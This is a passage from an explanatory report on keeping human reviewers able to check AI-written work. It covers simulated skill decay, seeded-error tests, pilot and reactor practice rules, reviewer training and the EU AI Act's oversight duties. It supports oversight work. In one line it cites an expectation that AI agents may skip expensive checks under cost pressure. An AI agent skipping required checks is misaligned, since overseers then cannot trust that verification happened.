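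Gan and Gan simulated how much practice an organisation would keep if it minimised its total costs, including the harm from errors it missed.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
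| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best automated checker catches nearly all errors until the software fails, and then only about a fifth. Because it starts retraining at once, it recovers most of the loss within ten periods.

These figures come from a simulation, not from measurements of real teams, and Gan and Gan chose its costs and rate of forgetting for illustration. In the simulation, good software still reduces missed errors overall. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the best automated checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during the failures, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

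The conclusion depends on people and software being substitutes. If skilled people also get more out of the software, better AI could make skill more valuable. The mammogram experiment is some evidence for this, since the most experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff if the software ever fails, but training does nothing for the decisions people have to make before it takes effect. Gan and Gan give a rule for the skill an organisation needs at the start:

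starting skill = required skill ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods until training counts − 1)

Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to count. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the new training counts. To still have 1 after those three losses, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

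The reserve grows quickly when a skill takes longer to learn. OpenAI required its GDPval experts to have at least four years' experience, so a period of one year would roughly fit that example. If training a replacement took ten years, the organisation would need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9⁹, or about 2.58 times the required skill. It could hold less if people already in training would qualify in time.

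Many organisations need no reserve. An official whose AI critic stops working can often wait a week or use another company's, but a hospital may have to decide the same day. People can also flag possible errors more readily while the software is down. In the simulation, the organisation with the best automated checker would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% if it accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%. A report with 980 sound claims would then produce about 196 false alarms instead of 49.

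When AI outputs are being checked, an unnoticed blind spot is probably more dangerous than an obvious breakdown. An AI checker that works well on flood reports might miss most of the errors in a landslide report and still return a short, tidy list of comments, so nobody would know to call on the skilled staff. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing the checker by itself on new cases from current work, since a fall in its score can expose the problem.

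### Measuring whether people can still check

An organisation can't manage its reserve of skill without measuring it. Gan and Gan propose a test based on seeded errors:

1. Choose the kind of error that people must be able to catch.
2. Plant examples in work that experts have already verified, and mix in sound items.
3. Have people check some of the items with the automated checker and others without it.
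4. Calculate d′ for both conditions, and repeat the test with new items months later.

In the middle row of the simulation, people working alone catch 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.645. With the automated checker they catch 91.1%, for a d′ of 2.99. Squaring these values gives 2.71 and 8.96, so the software adds 6.25. If the software's squared d′ were higher than 6.25 when tested alone, people might be ignoring some of its evidence, or might be deferring to it instead of using their own.

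The test needs many items. With 100 errors and 100 sound items, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish this team from one that catches 90% of errors unaided, but too large to detect the skill the team would lose in a single period.

This test suits short pieces of work, such as changes to a program, better than long reports. If each of the 200 items were a 50,000-word report that took 6.5 hours to read, the test would take one person 1,300 hours, or most of a working year. An employer could plant several errors in each report or pool the results of a whole team, but would then learn less about any individual.

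Gan and Gan also suggest an experiment to find out whether automated checkers weaken people's skills. A company would introduce the software to its teams in random order, periodically test everyone without it, and randomly assign some teams extra training. This would separate lost skill from the other possible causes that the Polish colonoscopy study couldn't rule out.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

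Some regulators already set a minimum amount of practice. *Conditions of licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again. Operators also take an annual test and practise for specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary.

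The rule for airline pilots is based on actions instead of hours. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three under the supervision of a check pilot. One of these take-offs must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, so the pilot practises for an emergency in which automation may be little help.

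Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total flying experience. They also cite simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation retain their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. That is a bad sign for report checkers, whose work is nearly all thinking. But these studies were observational, so better pilots may have chosen to fly manually more often.

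A minimum number of landings doesn't guarantee much manual flying in between. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually, so it couldn't tell whether airlines had followed its advice. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time. PBS reported that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

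The auditors also looked at how airlines taught pilots to monitor the automation, which is closer to what a checker does. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. An earlier federal study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) has since added advice on monitoring and manual flying, but only as recommended practice.

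Gan and Gan suggest that employers apply three parts of the reactor rules to people who review AI work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum. If the minimum were 60 hours a quarter, the same as a reactor operator's five 12-hour shifts, it would take up about 12% of a full-time job and give a reviewer enough time to read nine 50,000-word reports carefully.

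The test is the most important of the three, because a person can spend 60 hours approving documents without really reading them. The aviation audit also suggests that an employer who only encourages practice may never find out whether it happened.

### Teaching people to read long texts

Practice rules help people who can already check. Schools could prepare future checkers by having students read whole books instead of extracts. In a study by Jo Westbrook and colleagues (2019), 20 English teachers in England read two challenging novels with their classes of 12- and 13-year-olds in 12 weeks, faster than they normally would. The students made an average of 8.5 months' progress on a standardised comprehension test, and the weaker readers made 16 months' progress.

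These are impressive gains for 12 weeks, but the study had no comparison group that kept to ordinary lessons. And students chosen for their low scores tend to do better on a second test, whatever happens in between. Half of the teachers received extra training in teaching comprehension, which made no difference to the results. If the gains are real, they probably came from the reading itself.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of a smaller effect. Sharon Vaughn and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned American eighth-grade history and social studies classes either to their usual lessons or to a programme that built up background knowledge and had students read and discuss texts. The programme raised scores on a standardised comprehension test by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student above about 58% of the class. Subject knowledge rose by a similar amount.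 This fits Hendrick's argument that students need knowledge as well as reading skills.

Neither study asked students to find errors, but whole novels resemble long reports in length and require students to remember details from many chapters earlier. A 13-year-old who started such lessons today would turn 30 in about 2043, so schools can't do much about a shortage of experienced checkers in the 2030s. Employers would have to train adults, and there seems to be no comparable trial of long reading with people who check documents for a living.

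### Training reviewers on known errors

Employers could train checkers on work whose errors experts have identified and agreed on. Trainees would mark the errors they find, then compare their answers with the experts'.

In the closest trial, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned about 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. They then sent the reviewers papers in which they had planted nine major errors. Reviewers with either kind of training found about three of the nine, and the others found about two. Six months later, the benefit had disappeared.

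Even the short-lived benefit is hard to interpret. Depending on the type of training, 84% or 92% of trained reviewers recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Every paper contained serious errors, so the researchers couldn't measure how often reviewers would wrongly reject a sound one. The training may have made people better at telling good papers from bad ones, or only more critical.

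The results suggest that a short course is unlikely to produce good checkers. They are weaker evidence about months of practice with feedback on every case, which is closer to how people learn a profession. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review which found that simulations with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. But many of those skills were physical procedures, where a trainee can quickly see what went wrong.

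How long training takes depends on what the person has to judge. The students in Mei and colleagues' review trained for three weeks to answer plain questions about research papers, while the professionals who graded GDPval had an average of fourteen years' experience. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that experience a person needs to check AI work in their field, so employers can't yet estimate the training time in Gan and Gan's reserve rule with much confidence.

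### Planting errors in everyday work

Seeded errors can also give people practice during their normal work. A manager could put a wrong cost in one of every twenty AI-written reports, tell the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it, and correct the report before anyone uses it.

Keeping checkers in practice matters more as AI improves and errors become rarer, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched cluttered images for a tool, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has read fifty sound reports in a row may similarly miss an error in the next one.

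Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, and those people then missed fewer targets when targets were rare again. The practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target. Seeding AI outputs with known errors might therefore lead checkers to catch more errors but also to raise more false alarms. That could still be worthwhile where a missed error would do serious harm.

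Airports already do this with X-ray machines that can add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag and tell the screener at once whether they spotted it. Reading a report is a very different task, though, and a convincing error in an argument is much harder to plant than a picture of a gun. If managers always planted wrong numbers, reviewers might learn to check the numbers and skim everything else.

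### Giving juniors work they can learn from

Employers could also keep some tasks for people even when AI would do them faster. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose that software for dividing work between people and AI should "perhaps" do this on purpose. It would give experienced people occasional tasks to maintain their skills, and juniors tasks slightly beyond what they can already do.

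The software would keep a record of each junior's progress. AI might begin by working on a task with the junior or providing a template, then help less as the junior improved. With reports like the one on flood defences, a new employee might first check that the costs match, then look up the sources, and only later judge whether anything important is missing. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch AI work, which they consider too passive.

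The proposal addresses the loss of junior work more directly than any course could, but no one has tested it in a trial. It also depends on juniors doing the task themselves, which Shen and Tamkin found hard to ensure in their pilot studies.

*Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why this might limit how much juniors learn. In the model, a student can work on each task, which takes effort but builds skill, or hand it to AI, which takes no effort and builds no skill. The teacher can choose the tasks but can't force the student to work. To get any effort, the teacher has to redesign the early tasks, and the student still ends up with less skill than if AI did not exist.

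The student in this model cares only about the present. A junior who wants to become a senior engineer has more reason to practise, so the model probably exaggerates the problem for ambitious employees. The model also suggests that AI could widen differences in skill. If AI makes effort more productive, better AI speeds up learning for skilled students and slows it for less skilled ones.

Catalini and colleagues are more hopeful about AI as a source of practice. They expect simulated work to help people discover what they are good at and master it sooner. A trainee might check dozens of AI-written flood reports with known errors in a month, instead of waiting years for a storm to expose a real mistake. The benefit would depend on how realistic the simulations were. If an AI system planted all the errors, trainees might never practise on the kinds it couldn't produce.

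### Asking people to explain what they approve

An employer can make it harder for staff to approve work they haven't read by having a colleague question them about it first. Before an official signs off an AI-written report, the colleague might spend fifteen minutes asking why it recommends a sea wall, which cost estimate it uses and what would change the conclusion. This adds about 4% to the time needed for a report that takes 6.5 hours to read carefully.

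STOC's author videos apply a similar idea to mathematical papers. The best evidence that such questions expose a lack of understanding comes from the journal TMLR, where most of the people behind ten weak submissions couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. There is also reason to expect the questions to change behaviour, since people in the 1996 experiments on accountability put more effort into verification. But no one seems to have tested whether people who expect questions find more errors in long AI outputs, or become better checkers over time.

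Tomašev and colleagues suggest a written version, in which experts explain each judgement in detail or list ways the decision could go wrong. This leaves a useful record, but a chatbot can write a plausible explanation in seconds. A conversation is harder to fake, but it requires colleagues who know enough to ask good questions, so it works best in organisations that still have them.

### Fellowships for oversight researchers

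A few people also need to design the methods that other checkers use. Fellowships train some of them by pairing newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers came out of one such fellowship at Anthropic.

The evidence about these programmes is mostly about what participants do next. In 2024, MATS, a fellowship for research on AI safety, surveyed people from its first four rounds. Of those who replied, 78% said they were working on AI alignment or control. Fewer than half replied, and the programme chooses people who already want such careers, so it is hard to know how many would have entered the field without it.

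Fellowships also can't supply checkers in large numbers. A few hundred researchers could improve AI critics considerably, because one good method can help everyone who uses it, but they couldn't read all the world's AI-written reports. Most of them know more about machine learning than about hydrology or law, so a similar programme for hydrologists, lawyers and doctors might produce more people who can test AI critics in those fields.

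### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has gone further than most governments in requiring competent overseers. Its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
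- stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- intervene or stop the system

Article 14 is mostly about design. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them support.

Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A more general duty to make sure that staff understand AI has applied since February 2025 and, according to Data Protection Report (2026), remains in place.

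The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, on how companies that provide AI should manage quality.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not say how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could cope without an automated tool. It sets no minimum hit rate and has no equivalent of the three landings required of pilots. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, organisations may also decide how to use their own staff and resources for oversight.

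Some of this vagueness makes sense, because a single rule could hardly fit both a hospital and a recruitment agency. Researchers also don't yet know enough to fill the gaps. The fundamental questions that Gaube and colleagues list as still open include who is qualified to oversee AI and under what conditions oversight works. But without a test of competence, an organisation might satisfy an inspector with course certificates. The *British Medical Journal* trial suggests that such certificates could be very weak evidence of competence six months later.

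The Act would probably not cover the flood report. A chatbot that helps draft a report for a town council isn't high-risk just because the subject is important. For most long AI outputs, the standard of checking will depend on employers, professional bodies and the courts.

### Who would pay?

Employers have several reasons to spend too little on practice. One is that the harm from errors often falls on other people. If a consultancy's report leads a town to build the wrong sea wall, the consultancy may lose part of its fee, while people in the next town along the coast lose their homes. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the middle automated checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the automated checker first fails, the organisation that bears 30% catches 23% of errors, compared with 50% for the one that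 bears all the harm.

Catalini and colleagues want the law to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, so that unverified AI output becomes less profitable. That would help where someone can trace the harm to a particular mistake. The incentive is weaker when the harm comes much later. For example, if a flawed sea wall stands for twenty years before a storm exposes the flaw, the consultancy responsible may no longer exist.

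Liability alone also wouldn't lead organisations to maintain much spare skill. The organisations in Gan and Gan's table already bear all of the harm from missed errors, yet the one with the best automated checker gives its staff no routine practice, because extra skill catches so few more errors while the software works. A regulator that wanted more protection would have to set a minimum skill level. In the simulation, requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of errors unaided would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. Its costs, including the harm from missed errors, would still be about a third lower than those of an organisation with the middle checker.

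Competition also gives firms a reason to cut back on training. A law firm that has its juniors draft contracts by hand will charge more than a rival that doesn't, and clients may not notice any difference in quality for years. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar pressure to make AI agents skip expensive checks, and propose making checks mandatory for some tasks, such as handling health data. Similarly, every airline has to meet the rules for pilots, so none can undercut the others by letting its pilots get out of practice.

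AI developers could also pay for training, since they profit from expert evaluators' skills. But they mostly hire people who learned those skills elsewhere, and their needs change quickly. A developer that spent five years training chemists might need linguists by the end.

Firms that train juniors also risk losing them. An engineering firm might spend years teaching someone to review flood reports, only for a competitor to hire them with a slightly higher salary. Each firm would therefore like the others to do the training, which is an argument for sharing the cost. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of verifying AI work as a public good and to widen access to simulated practice.

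Britain already funds apprenticeships through a levy of 0.5% on large employers' pay bills. A government could use a similar levy to pay for juniors' unaided work and for the seniors who supervise it. The funding would need to depend on juniors' results in tests without AI rather than on hours of attendance, or employers would have an incentive to provide the cheapest course that qualified.
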